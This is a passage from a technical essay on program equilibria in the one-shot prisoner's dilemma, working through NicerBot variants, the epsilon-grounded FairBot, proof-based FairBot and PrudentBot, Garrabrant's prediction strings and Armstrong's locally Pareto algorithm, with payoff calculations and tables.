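Random errors that are as often too high as too low do much less harm. Suppose two additive NicerBots with ε = 0.05 make errors of 0.01 in either direction. Each response still raises the level by at least 0.04 until it reaches 1, where it stays because even a prediction of 0.99 leads to full cooperation. Under the proportional form, the level keeps slipping a little below 1 and recovering. If predictions can't exceed 1, it averages about 0.98.

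*Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* proposes getting cooperation by fixing the agents' starting point instead of adding a bias. Each player receives a prediction, which is a string of Cs (cooperate) and Ds (defect). The first letter is a sample of what the opponent will do, the second is a sample of what the opponent predicts the player will do, and so on. To work out how two strategies fare, Garrabrant gives one player an empty prediction, passes its move to the other as a prediction, passes that player's move back, and continues indefinitely. The frequencies in the resulting sequence give the probabilities of cooperation.

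Garrabrant's ProbabilisticFairBot cooperates if its prediction is empty and otherwise copies the prediction's first letter. When two ProbabilisticFairBots play each other, the first move is C and every later move copies it, so they always cooperate. Many probabilities of cooperation would be consistent, and the response to an empty prediction is what makes theirs 1. ProbabilisticFairBot also never cooperates with a higher probability than its opponent, so it avoids NicerBot's loss against DefectBot.

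A favourable start sustains cooperation only if no one makes a mistake. Garrabrant assumes accurate predictions. Suppose instead that each player misreads one letter in a hundred, taking C for D or D for C. A single misreading turns a run of cooperation into a run of defection, which lasts until the next misreading. In the long run the players cooperate half the time, however rare the errors are. If each player also cooperated with probability 0.05 regardless of what it read, as a proportional NicerBot does, they would cooperate about 86 per cent of the time, because the bias keeps restoring cooperation after mistakes.

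### An opponent that leans toward defection

Suppose that NicerBot uses the proportional form and its opponent cooperates slightly less than NicerBot does, following q = (1 − μ)p, where μ (mu) is a small number. The opponent may do this on purpose, to come out slightly ahead, or it may be an exact matcher that always underestimates by the same percentage. The result is the same in both cases because the rule is the same.

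Substituting the opponent's rule into NicerBot's gives p = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − μ)p, and so

**p = ε / (ε + μ − εμ).**

If ε and μ are both 0.05, then p is about 0.51 and q about 0.49. NicerBot gets about 1.95 and its opponent about 2.05. Both would get 3 if the opponent dropped its bias and matched NicerBot. An opponent that leans toward defection therefore beats NicerBot by about 0.1, but scores almost a full point less than it would by matching.

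When both biases are small, the product εμ hardly matters and p is close to ε/(ε + μ), so p depends on the ratio of the biases rather than their size. If both shrink to 0.005, p is still about 0.50. Even a tiny opposing bias therefore lowers p substantially unless it is much smaller than ε. With ε = 0.05, p is 0.84 when μ = 0.01 and only 0.34 when μ = 0.1.

NicerBot can do better against such an opponent by being more generous. If it raises ε from 0.05 to 0.2 while μ stays at 0.05, p rises to 0.83 and q to 0.79. NicerBot's payoff rises from 1.95 to 2.54, though its opponent gains more and now gets 2.71. Against DefectBot, NicerBot would lose 0.2 with the larger ε instead of 0.05.

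The additive form sustains cooperation better against this kind of opponent. When ε and μ are both 0.05, NicerBot always cooperates and the opponent cooperates with probability 0.95. Once μ exceeds ε, NicerBot's probability of cooperating falls to ε/μ, which is one half when ε is 0.05 and μ is 0.1.

NicerBot does worse against an opponent that subtracts a fixed amount μ, so that q = p − μ with a floor of 0. If μ is smaller than ε, NicerBot still cooperates for certain and the opponent cooperates with probability 1 − μ. If μ is larger than ε, the opponent defects for certain and NicerBot cooperates with probability ε, as it would against DefectBot. If the two are equal, NicerBot's rule p = q + ε and the opponent's rule q = p − ε are the same equation, so every pair of probabilities that satisfies it is a fixed point, and the rules again do not determine how much the agents cooperate.

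## Copying a simulated opponent, and whether deviating pays

No one can build a reflective oracle, but the ε-grounded FairBot follows NicerBot's rule with ordinary computing, by running the opponent's program once.

The program receives the opponent's source code and has access to its own. Oesterheld's 2022 note writes it in three lines, which amount to this:

1. With probability ε, do line 2. Otherwise, skip to line 3.
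2. Return "cooperate" and stop.
3. Run the opponent's program against this one, and return whatever it returns.

On line 3, the program passes its own source code to the opponent's program, which then gets the same input as in the real encounter. If the language doesn't let a program read its own code, the programmer can write a quine, a program that reproduces its own text.

If the opponent cooperates with probability q against this program, line 3 returns "cooperate" with probability q. The program therefore follows the proportional form of NicerBot, p = ε + (1 − ε)q, without calculating q.

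An agent that copies its simulated opponent matches the opponent's probability of cooperating, not the opponent's actual move, because the simulated run and the real run use separate random draws. The payoff formula 3q + 1 − p therefore still applies.

### Why two copies stop, and why they cooperate

Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each program cooperates at once with probability 0.05 and otherwise runs the other player's program. The chance of at least n nested calls is 0.95ⁿ, which shrinks toward 0 as n grows, so the programs halt with probability 1.

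The average length of the chain follows from a short equation. Let N be the average number of further calls. With probability 1 − ε the program makes one call, and the program it calls is then in the same position as the caller was. So N = (1 − ε)(1 + N), which gives

**N = (1 − ε)/ε.**

For ε = 0.05, N is 19. Half of all chains end within 13 further calls, but about one in 170 has 100 or more. Player 2's program starts its own chain, so the two programs together make 38 further calls on average.

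A chain can end only on line 2, where the innermost program cooperates. Each calling program copies the result of the program it called, so the real move is also to cooperate. Both players therefore cooperate every time and get 3 each. The random draws affect only how long the programs run.

If only one program has an ε above 0, the chain takes about twice as long, because only every other call can end it.

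A time limit can spoil this result. Filan recalls a tournament that disqualified any program that ran for too long. If the organisers instead stopped each player's chain after n calls, counting the first, and recorded an unfinished program as defecting, then with ε = 0.05 each player would cooperate with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 0.64 for a limit of 20 calls and 0.994 for a limit of 100. Two proportional NicerBots that start from full defection reach the same probabilities after n revisions, because each call applies the rule once, just as each revision does.

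### A repeated game inside a single encounter

Oesterheld's comparison with tit for tat becomes exact if we read a chain of simulations from the inside out. The innermost program cooperates with no input, as tit for tat does in the first round. Each program further out copies the result it receives, as tit for tat copies the opponent's last move. The move actually played corresponds to the last round. Each level of the chain contains only one player's move, but this is enough because tit for tat depends only on the opponent's last move.

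Cooper and colleagues describe each program as being on the first "time step" with probability ε and otherwise simulating the step before its own. The number of rounds is therefore random, with the same distribution as in a repeated game that ends with probability ε after each round. Players in the program game receive a payoff only for the last round. Round t is the last with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, so the expected payoff is an average over all rounds, weighted by these probabilities. Economists often weight the rounds of a repeated game in the same way to represent players who care less about later rounds.

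We can check this against DefectBot. In the repeated game, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, while a player who always defects gets 4 in the first round and 1 in every later round. With ε = 0.05, the first round has weight 0.05 and the later rounds together have weight 0.95, so tit for tat averages 0.95 and the defector averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 = 1.15. The ε-grounded FairBot and DefectBot get the same payoffs in their single encounter.

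Oesterheld's general construction replaces tit for tat with another repeated-game strategy, π. The resulting program, the ε-grounded πBot, needs to specify what to do when it runs no simulation, which happens with probability ε, and how to respond to the move it sees when it does run one. Oesterheld proves that the program inherits properties of the strategy and elicits the same responses from opponents. One inherited property is exploitability, which in the interview with Filan means how much more the other player can get than the player using the strategy. DefectBot therefore gets 0.2 more than tit for tat, just as it does against the ε-grounded FairBot.

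This makes some of the literature on the repeated prisoner's dilemma useful for single encounters. Generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after a defection, has a single-encounter counterpart because it too depends only on the opponent's last move. Win-stay, lose-switch has no counterpart because it also depends on the player's own last move, which it repeats if the opponent cooperated and changes if the opponent defected. Grim trigger has none either, because it defects forever after a single defection and so depends on the whole history.

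A program could try to get this extra information by simulating itself as well as its opponent. But each call would then start two more with probability 0.95, or 1.9 on average, so the calls would multiply faster than they ended. An ε above one half would stop the growth, but Filan points out that the program would then hardly be simulating at all. In Cooper and colleagues' solution, each program draws its time step before it runs anything, then controls the random numbers it gives its simulations so that they start on earlier steps. This method lets the programs look back over the whole history and handle more than two players.

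### The cost of a small bias

A small ε loses little to DefectBot but makes the simulations long.

| ε | Average further calls | Chance of more than 100 further calls | Loss against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | below one in a billion | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 36% | 0.01 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 90% | 0.001 |

Reducing the loss to a tenth of its size makes the chain about ten times as long.

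In their 2026 interview, Filan suggests to Oesterheld that this is wasteful, because the programs go back and forth many times to reach a result that anyone could see in advance. Two proof-based FairBots only have to find one proof, so the time they need does not depend on any ε.

Oesterheld agrees, "especially if you have a very low epsilon", but suggests that the programs don't have to make all these calls. Before running its opponent, a program could pass both programs through a compiler, which translates code and often simplifies it. If the compiler recognised two programs of this type, it could draw the simulation depth directly from the geometric distribution. It would then start with the move that the innermost program makes without simulating its opponent, and apply each program's response in turn until it reached the real move. For two ε-grounded FairBots, the innermost move is always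 "cooperate" and every response copies the move before it, so the compiler could return "cooperate" without drawing a depth.

Filan objects that such a compiler is already checking for proofs of a kind. Oesterheld accepts this but says that it would check only for specific patterns, as ordinary compilers do, and would not need a general search for proofs. The compiler could still miss a pattern because the opponent's programmer wrote it differently, just as a stray space defeats the exact-copy program. The consequences are much milder here, though, because the program would then run the simulations and cooperate later. The shortcut also has to be correct when it applies, because if the compiler misidentified DefectBot as a FairBot, the program would cooperate with it for certain.

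### Is NicerBot a best response to itself?

In *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, Garrabrant objects, among other things, that NicerBot "is not a best response to itself". If so, a self-interested player who expected to face NicerBot would submit something else, and two NicerBots would not be an equilibrium. Whether the objection holds depends on what the player is choosing and which form of NicerBot they face.

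Two NicerBots cooperate for certain. If a player chooses only an action and the other agent's behaviour is fixed, the player gets 4 instead of 3 by defecting. But this is the dominance argument again, and it would rule out every program that ever cooperates, including the exact-copy program and the proof-based FairBot.

In a program game, the player chooses a program, and the opponent's program reads it. If the opponent is a proportional NicerBot, it cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, where p is now the probability with which the player's program cooperates. Substituting this into 3q + 1 − p gives

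**payoff = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.**

If ε is below 2/3, the payoff rises with p, reaching 3 at p = 1. With ε = 0.05, the player gets 1.15 by defecting for certain, and each extra 0.1 of cooperation lowers its payoff by 0.1 directly but raises it by 0.285 by making NicerBot more likely to cooperate. NicerBot cooperates for certain against itself, so it is a best response to itself. At ε = 2/3, the player gets 3 whatever it does. With a larger ε, NicerBot cooperates too readily to deter defection. If ε is 0.8, a player who always defects gets 3.4.

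The calculation covers every program because a program affects the payoff only through the probability p it produces. It explains the limit of two thirds in Oesterheld's result about two ε-grounded FairBots. Tit for tat has the same limit in the repeated game. With these payoffs, always cooperating is the best response to tit for tat if the chance of another round is at least one third, which means the chance that the game ends is at most two thirds.

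To exploit the ε-grounded FairBot, a program would need to cooperate when simulated and defect in the real encounter, which would earn it 4. It cannot use its input to distinguish the two, because it receives the same source code in both cases. A program that could recognise a simulation by some other sign, such as the time on the computer's clock, might still succeed.

The best choice is different against the additive form of NicerBot, which cooperates with probability min(1, p + ε). When p is at most 1 − ε, the player's payoff is 3(p + ε) + 1 − p = 1 + 3ε + 2p, which rises with p. Above 1 − ε, NicerBot always cooperates, so the payoff is 4 − p, which falls as p rises. The player therefore does best at p = 1 − ε, which earns 3 + ε.

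The table compares the player's payoffs against the two forms, with ε = 0.05, and against an exact matcher.

| Player's probability of cooperating | Exact matcher | Additive form | Proportional form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 2.80 | 2.95 | 2.82 |
| 0.95 | 2.90 | **3.05** | 2.91 |
| 1 | **3.00** | 3.00 | **3.00** |

Garrabrant's objection is therefore correct for the additive form, which is the one Garrabrant describes. Deviating gains the player only 0.05 but lowers NicerBot's payoff from 3 to 2.85.

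### How much punishment is enough

Suppose an agent responds to an opponent's p with probability g(p). The opponent can't gain by falling short of full cooperation if 3g(p) + 1 − p is at most 3 for every p, which is the same as

**1 − g(p) ≥ (1 − p)/3.**

In words, the agent's shortfall from full cooperation must be at least a third of the opponent's. To deter the player in Oesterheld's example, who cooperates 95 per cent of the time, an agent must cooperate with probability at most about 0.983. With ε = 0.05, the proportional form easily meets this condition, but the additive form does not.

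A designer could fix this and keep most of the additive form's resistance to underestimates by adding ε as before but never closing more than half of the remaining distance to 1, so that p = min(q + ε, (1 + q)/2). With ε = 0.05, this rule matches the additive form for predictions up to 0.9 and responds to a prediction of 0.95 with 0.975. An opponent now does best by cooperating with certainty, and full cooperation is still the only fixed point because the rule responds to any prediction below 1 with a higher probability. If both agents underestimate each other by 0.01, they cooperate with probability 0.99, compared with 0.81 for the proportional form. But like the additive form, this rule needs a numerical estimate of q, so one simulated run is not enough.

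This analysis assumes that NicerBot finds out when its opponent changes programs. A program that reads or runs the opponent's code will find out, but a person or an institution might not. Suppose a proportional NicerBot detects a switch to "always defect" with probability d and otherwise keeps cooperating. The defector's expected payoff is then 4 − 3d(1 − ε), which is 4 if NicerBot never detects the switch, as with fixed behaviour, and 1 + 3ε if it always does. With ε = 0.05, defecting is no longer worthwhile once d exceeds about 0.35, so this holds even if NicerBot misses most such switches.

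### Designers who undercut each other

If both designers pursue small gains, like the 0.05 gain against the additive form, they can lose all the cooperation they started with.

Suppose each designer uses the additive rule with ε = 0.05 but may cap its agent's probability of cooperating below 1. Both caps start at 1. Designer 2 notices that a cap of 0.95 earns more and switches to it. Designer 2's agent now cooperates with probability at most 0.95, and reaches that level once designer 1's agent cooperates with probability 0.90, so designer 1 does best with a cap of 0.90. By the same reasoning, designer 2 then lowers its cap to 0.85.

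| Number of cuts | Cap 1 | Cap 2 | Payoff 1 | Payoff 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 2.95 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 2.65 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 2.75 | 2.55 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each cut from the second to the twentieth raises the payoff of the designer who makes it by 0.10 and lowers the other designer's by 0.30. After 21 cuts, both agents always defect.

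This is a problem even if the designers each submit a cap only once, without seeing the other's. The only equilibrium is then for both to choose 0. At any other pair of caps, at least one designer would do better with a cap 0.05 below the other's, or with 0 if the other's is below 0.05.

Far-sighted designers might see where the cuts lead and refuse to start, but the rule itself gives them no reason to refuse. The problem doesn't arise with the proportional form, because a designer who lowers the cap from 1 to 0.95 gets about 2.91 instead of 3. With the additive form, a smaller ε reduces the gain from each cut, but some cut always raises the designer's payoff, so a smaller ε only increases the number of steps to full defection.

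### Meeting a program that searches for proofs

Two ε-grounded FairBots cooperate even if their designers wrote them separately and chose different values of ε. However, one of the designers might not have used simulation at all. If programs of different types defected against each other, designers would still have to agree on a method in advance, much as users of the exact-copy program have to agree on its exact text.

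Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that the main types cooperate with each other. In the simplest case, the ε-grounded FairBot faces a program by Critch and colleagues that cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove because the FairBot either cooperates on line 2 or copies the other program's move on line 3, so if the other program cooperates, the FairBot does too. The other program therefore finds its proof and cooperates, and so does the FairBot.

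The proof-based FairBot has to prove that its opponent cooperates before it will cooperate. Oesterheld's argument combines two facts. If there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, the proof-based FairBot cooperates by definition. And if the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded FairBot does too, as before. So if there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate. This statement is itself provable, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, and both programs cooperate.

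Arithmetic has no axioms about chance, so Oesterheld treats a random program as an ordinary program that also receives an endless string of random bits. If ε is 1/16, the ε-grounded FairBot stops on line 2 when the first four bits are all 0. A proof about it needs to consider only two cases, strings that begin with four 0s and strings that don't. The proof doesn't have to address the length of a chain of simulations, and no long chain occurs in this encounter, because the ε-grounded FairBot runs its opponent at most once and the opponent searches for a proof instead of running anything. That one run may still be slow, since it includes the whole search.

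The bias prevents cooperation with PrudentBot, another program from Barasz and colleagues. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The ε-grounded FairBot fails this test because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, so PrudentBot defects. Oesterheld relaxes the test so that PrudentBot requires only a probability of defection of at least θ (theta). The two programs then cooperate as long as θ is no more than 1 − ε, or 0.95 when ε is 0.05. A designer who expects to face versions of PrudentBot with a high θ therefore has another reason to keep ε small.

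When ε is above 0 and at most 2/3, and θ is within this limit, any two of these four types of program cooperate. They also form an equilibrium, because no program can get more than 3 against any of them. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of the four. The cooperation among the four types is good evidence that cooperation doesn't depend on a shared method. However, the proofs cover four programs that researchers designed to cooperate in this game, and don't show that a more complicated, general-purpose program would pass the same tests.

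### Looking for niceness instead

Long chains of simulations and difficult proofs both arise because each program has to work out how the other will respond to it. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a 2026 post, describes an attempt to avoid this by checking whether the opponent is "nice", meaning that it does not try to exploit an opponent it expects to cooperate. The program would cooperate with nice programs and defect against all others. The author hoped that it would itself be nice, so that two such programs would recognise each other and cooperate without a chain of simulations.

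The first version of the testing program runs its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates if the opponent does. The ε-grounded FairBot passes this test after only two nested calls. But another program can exploit the test by running its own opponent with an empty input in place of source code. CooperateBot ignores its input and cooperates, so the other program copies that move and passes the test. In the real encounter, the simulated testing program crashes because it has no source code to run. The other program then defects and gets 4, while the testing program gets 0.

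The author concludes that an opponent can always tell a test against such a naive program from the real encounter. The ε-grounded FairBot is much harder to fool, because it runs the opponent against itself. With ε = 0.05, the program that defeats the test cooperates with the ε-grounded FairBot about 5 per cent of the time, and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates about 10 per cent of the time. It gets 1.05, slightly more than from mutual defection.

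In the second version, the testing program edits a copy of the opponent's code, inserting the answer "cooperate" wherever the opponent would simulate the testing program's move against it. The testing program then cooperates if the edited code can no longer defect. The ε-grounded FairBot passes, since line 2 cooperates anyway and line 3 now copies "cooperate". The edit replaces only simulations of the actual encounter. Suppose an opponent cooperates only with programs that cooperate with DefectBot. If the edit also inserted "cooperate" where this opponent simulates the testing program against DefectBot, the opponent would pass the test even though it defects against the testing program. Strategies would also have to follow rules about how they refer to their opponents, because a program could otherwise hide a simulation from the edit by giving the opponent another name.

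Even if all of this worked, the author sees two problems that no further patch would remove. One is that the test can't recognise a nice program that never simulates its opponent, and the testing program is itself such a program. When two copies of it meet, neither finds a simulation to replace, so neither can establish that the other is nice, and both defect. The edit could also replace the results of inspections like the testing program's own, but these inspections examine modified programs. A hostile program could modify its opponent into one that always defects, inspect that, and use the result to choose its move. Replacing that result with "cooperate" would make the hostile program look nice.

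A definition based on proofs doesn't have this difficulty. *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* defines betrayal as defecting even though there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. A fair player defects only if it can't prove that its opponent won't betray it. Fair players never betray anyone, because a proof that the opponent cooperates also proves that the opponent won't betray them, so they cooperate. Two players who can each prove that the other is fair therefore both cooperate. A commenter on the niceness post called this the provability version of niceness. It works for two copies, but it brings back the general proof search that the test was meant to avoid.

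The other problem is that a program can be nice and still fail to detect that its opponent will cooperate. For example, BudgetBot simulates its opponent for up to a second and copies the result, but defects if it runs out of time. The testing program correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. BudgetBot then has to simulate the testing program's analysis, and if that takes more than a second, it defects even though the testing program cooperates.

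Simulation doesn't prevent this either, as the author points out. Suppose BudgetBot meets an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05, and a second is long enough to run the FairBot 50 times. The chance that none of those runs stops on line 2 is 0.95⁵⁰, so BudgetBot runs out of time and defects in about 8 per cent of encounters.

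## Unconditional cooperators and agents that hold out for more

NicerBot also cooperates with opponents that would cooperate anyway. Against CooperateBot, q is 1, so both forms of the rule always cooperate and get 3, although defecting would get 4. With ε = 0.05, this loss of 1 is twenty times what NicerBot loses to DefectBot. Exact matchers and both kinds of FairBot have the same fault, and Barasz and colleagues write that the proof-based FairBot "wastes utility" by it. The usual example is a rock with the word "cooperate" on it. A player can't change what the rock does, so it gains nothing by cooperating with it.

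How much NicerBot loses by cooperating with unconditional cooperators depends on how common they are. Suppose a share c of opponents cooperate unconditionally and the rest are proportional NicerBots with ε = 0.05. NicerBot gets 3 from every opponent. A player who could tell the two types apart, and defected only against the unconditional cooperators, would average 3 + c. A player who always defected would get 4 from the unconditional cooperators and 1.15 from the NicerBots, and would average more than 3 only if c is above about 65 per cent.

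### A CooperateBot that may be a test

When Filan raises this objection, Oesterheld replies that it depends on where the opponent came from. Someone who has thought about program games probably wouldn't submit CooperateBot itself, but might choose at random from a list of programs that starts with CooperateBot. The second program simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and cooperates only if the opponent does. Each later program runs the same test with the program just before it in place of CooperateBot.

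A player that meets CooperateBot then can't tell whether the encounter is real or a simulation run by the next program on the list. Defecting gains 1 if the author really submitted CooperateBot, but loses 3 if the author submitted the next program, which will detect the defection and defect in return. Cooperating is therefore at least as good if the author picks the next program at least a third as often as CooperateBot. The same comparison applies at every later step. If the list is endless and each program is 1 − ε times as likely as the one before it, this requires ε to be at most 2/3, the same limit as for the ε-grounded FairBot. Oesterheld notes that the two schemes are similar. Here the author randomises once, before the game, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot randomises while it runs. If the list is finite, a player can safely defect against the last program, because no other program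 tests how players treat it.

A program that exploits CooperateBot does badly against such an author. PrudentBot, for example, gets 4 against CooperateBot, but the next program defects against PrudentBot because of this. PrudentBot then defects too, and the same happens with every program further up the list. With ε = 0.05, PrudentBot averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.15, while a program that cooperates with everything on the list gets 3.

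### Rocks, water bottles and careless programmers

Filan replies that the world contains many more non-agents than agents. A player who follows Oesterheld's advice has to decide which is which, and may have to ask what a water bottle would have done if physics were different. Filan adds that people submit badly written programs to real tournaments, and that a good program should take advantage of them.

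Oesterheld mostly agrees about tournaments, and guesses that perhaps 30 per cent of entries don't work. The water bottle case depends on whether anyone has a reason to simulate how the player treats the bottle. Filan points out that the bottle's designers did think about how people would use it, so even this question has no clear answer.

They agree that a player should exploit an opponent whose behaviour doesn't depend on the player's own. They differ over how easily a program could find this out. Filan considers a program that checks whether a strategic author designed its opponent. If so, the program acts as an ε-grounded FairBot, and if not, it defects. But different designers would write the check differently, and some checks would be wrong. The extra code would also make the program harder for a proof-based opponent to analyse.

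How accurate the check must be depends on how many opponents cooperate unconditionally. Exploiting an unconditional cooperator gains 1, while defecting by mistake against a proportional NicerBot with ε = 0.05 loses 1.85. If 30 per cent of opponents cooperate unconditionally and the rest are NicerBots, the check is worthwhile as long as it mistakes fewer than about 23 per cent of the NicerBots for unconditional cooperators. If only 1 per cent cooperate unconditionally, it can misjudge no more than about one NicerBot in 180. A crude check is therefore good enough for a tournament with many careless entries, but not for a game among experts.

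### Why the opponent's probability is not enough information

No response rule lets an agent both exploit CooperateBot and cooperate fully with a copy of itself. To cooperate fully with its copy, the agent must respond to q = 1 with p = 1. CooperateBot also has q = 1, so the agent cooperates with it too. To treat the two differently, the agent needs to know something besides how likely the opponent is to cooperate in this encounter.

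Barasz and colleagues prove a similar result for programs that act on proofs about their opponents. If such a program considers only how its opponent behaves toward it, it can't achieve mutual cooperation with the proof-based FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. PrudentBot avoids this by also considering how its opponent behaves toward DefectBot. It cooperates with FairBot, which defects against DefectBot, and exploits CooperateBot, which cooperates with DefectBot.

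Oesterheld finds this test "hacky", and Filan says that it checks the wrong thing. It should check whether the opponent would still cooperate if PrudentBot defected, and the opponent's treatment of DefectBot is only a rough guide to that. If a program cooperates with DefectBot but copies everyone else's move, PrudentBot defects against it, the program copies the defection, and both get 1 instead of the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

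Filan suggests a more direct test, in which an agent looks for a proof that "if I defect, my opponent cooperates" and defects if it finds one. This exploits CooperateBot, but Oesterheld sees a possible problem when two copies meet. Each may need to prove that the other's search will fail, and ordinary arithmetic can't prove that a search for a proof of a false statement will fail, because it can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot has the same difficulty with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues solve it by letting PrudentBot use the consistency of arithmetic as an extra axiom in that part of its search. Without it, PrudentBot couldn't cooperate with itself.

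### Reading a string of predictions

In a repeated game, a player could defect once and see how the opponent responds. Garrabrant's *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* allows something similar in a single encounter, because a player's string of predictions also shows what the opponent expects that player to do.

Suppose a player receives the string CDC. The first letter means that the opponent will cooperate, the second that it predicts the player will defect, and the third that it expects the player to predict cooperation. An opponent that cooperates while predicting defection looks like CooperateBot.

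Garrabrant generates these strings from a chain of moves that starts with an empty prediction. A coin flip decides which player goes first, and each later prediction lists all the moves so far, latest first.

ProbabilisticFairBot uses only the first letter, so it cooperates fully with CooperateBot. Garrabrant's ProbabilisticPrudentBot uses more of the string:

- If the prediction has no letters or one letter, defect.
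- If it has two or three letters, cooperate.
- If it is longer and begins with CDC, defect.
- If it is exactly CCCD or CCCDC, defect.
- Otherwise, copy the first letter.

The table follows its game against CooperateBot when ProbabilisticPrudentBot goes first.

| Move | Player | Prediction | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | empty | D |
| 2 | CooperateBot | D | C |
| 3 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CD | C |
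| 4 | CooperateBot | CCD | C |
| 5 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CCCD | D |
| 6 | CooperateBot | DCCCD | C |
| 7 | ProbabilisticPrudentBot | CDCCCD | D |

From move 7 onward, every prediction that ProbabilisticPrudentBot gets begins with CDC, so it always defects. The full sequence is DCCCDCDCDC and so on. The first few moves don't affect the long-run frequencies, so ProbabilisticPrudentBot defects with probability 1 and gets 4, and CooperateBot gets 0.

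The defection on move 1 tests whether the opponent copies it. ProbabilisticFairBot would, so the sequence would start DDCC. At move 5, ProbabilisticPrudentBot would then read CCDD instead of CCCD, copy the first letter and keep cooperating. Two ProbabilisticPrudentBots produce the same sequence and also cooperate forever. An opponent that cooperates outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise copies, such as a proportional NicerBot, sometimes looks like CooperateBot at first, but it and ProbabilisticPrudentBot still settle into full cooperation. ProbabilisticPrudentBot never cooperates with a higher probability than its opponent, so DefectBot can't exploit it at all.

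However, the test makes cooperation more fragile. Suppose each player misreads any letter with the same small probability. Two ProbabilisticFairBots then cooperate half the time, as calculated earlier. For two ProbabilisticPrudentBots, misreading either of the first two letters can end a run of cooperation, because CDC at the start also triggers defection. Only misreading the first letter can end a run of defection. Cooperation therefore breaks down twice as easily as it recovers, so in the long run the two bots cooperate only about a third of the time.

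### A starting value in place of a bias

If ProbabilisticFairBot defected on an empty prediction instead of cooperating, two copies would defect forever and get 1 each. ProbabilisticPrudentBot defects on an empty prediction but compensates by cooperating on two or three letters. In both programs, this early cooperation serves the same purpose as NicerBot's bias, and it does not lower their long-run payoffs because it applies only to short strings.

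But both players need a suitable start. If an ordinary ProbabilisticFairBot meets a version that starts by defecting, the coin flip for who goes first determines the outcome. They cooperate forever if the ordinary one goes first and defect forever if the other does, so each averages 2. A NicerBot alone would be enough to bring an exact matcher to full cooperation.

A commenter on the post raises two objections. The first is that no program can always work out how a game ends, even when each player reads only a limited part of its string. One example is a player that cooperates if a certain computer program halts in fewer steps than the string has letters. If the program halts after 1,000 steps, the player only has to check whether its string has more than 1,000 letters. If the program never halts, the player always defects and doesn't have to read any letters. But to predict the player's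 long-run behaviour, we would have to know whether the program ever halts, and no general method can determine this. The commenter expects the problem to go away if every player comes with a provable limit on how many letters it reads.

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that nothing in the real world gives players these predictions, so they would have to calculate the long-run behaviour themselves. An opponent could also act like ProbabilisticFairBot whenever its string is finite and defect when it is infinite. To rule this out, each player would need a proof that the other follows the rules of the framework. The commenter argues that if two players can each find such a proof about the other, they "may as well use it to cooperate". This seems right for players who search for proofs. Players who run each other can avoid infinite strings by using the ε-grounded FairBot, but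 this brings back the loss of ε against DefectBot.

### Moving toward whatever benefits both

Taylor's description of NicerBot was a response to algorithms by Armstrong that don't copy the opponent at all. In *Reflective oracles and superationality*, Armstrong calls the simplest one "locally Pareto". An outcome is Pareto optimal if nothing would make one player better off without making another worse off. The algorithm has three steps:

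1. Use the oracle to estimate both agents' probabilities of cooperating, p and q, to within a small error δ.
2. Check whether some small change in the two probabilities would benefit both agents.
3. If so, make the move that the change calls for with probability ε, and otherwise cooperate with the predicted probability p. If not, simply cooperate with probability p.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if both agents raise their probabilities of cooperating by 0.01, each loses 0.01 from its own cooperation and gains 0.03 from the other's. They can make such a change whenever p and q are both below 1, and it calls for cooperation, so the agent's probability must satisfy p = ε + (1 − ε)p. This is NicerBot's proportional rule with the agent's own probability in place of the opponent's. It holds only if p = 1, which contradicts p being below 1, so at least one of the two agents cooperates for certain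 at any fixed point.

Against DefectBot, that agent has to be the locally Pareto one. Both players would gain if both cooperated slightly more, and the algorithm doesn't check whether DefectBot would do so. It therefore cooperates with certainty and gets 0, while DefectBot gets 4. Against CooperateBot, no change benefits both players, so any p is consistent and the algorithm gets between 3 and 4, depending on the oracle. Two copies of the algorithm might get 3 each, or one might get 0 and the other 4.

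Armstrong's repair has the agent calculate the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, which is 1 here, and defect if the predicted outcome pays clearly less. Against DefectBot, cooperating with probability p pays 1 − p, so the agent ends up cooperating with a probability of about the size of δ, which can be far smaller than ε. Two copies still always reach an outcome in which one of them cooperates for certain, but the other must now cooperate with probability at least 1/3. At worst, the certain cooperator gets 1 and the other gets about 3.67.

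The word "locally" points to a limit in other games. In a stag hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt stag, but a hunter who goes after stag alone gets nothing, and either can catch a hare without help. If both hunt hare, a small shift toward stag benefits neither, so the algorithm can get stuck there. Armstrong considers a version that keeps moving toward stag anyway, but against an opponent that always hunts hare, it can end up with a payoff of 3/4 instead of the 3 it would get from hunting hare.

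### When both demand too much

An agent that raises its minimum, say from 1 to 2, does better against CooperateBot and against the original locally Pareto algorithm. But when two such agents meet, mutual defection becomes a fixed point, because it gives each of them less than 2 and both respond by defecting. Full cooperation is also a fixed point, so the outcome depends on the oracle, as it does for exact matchers.

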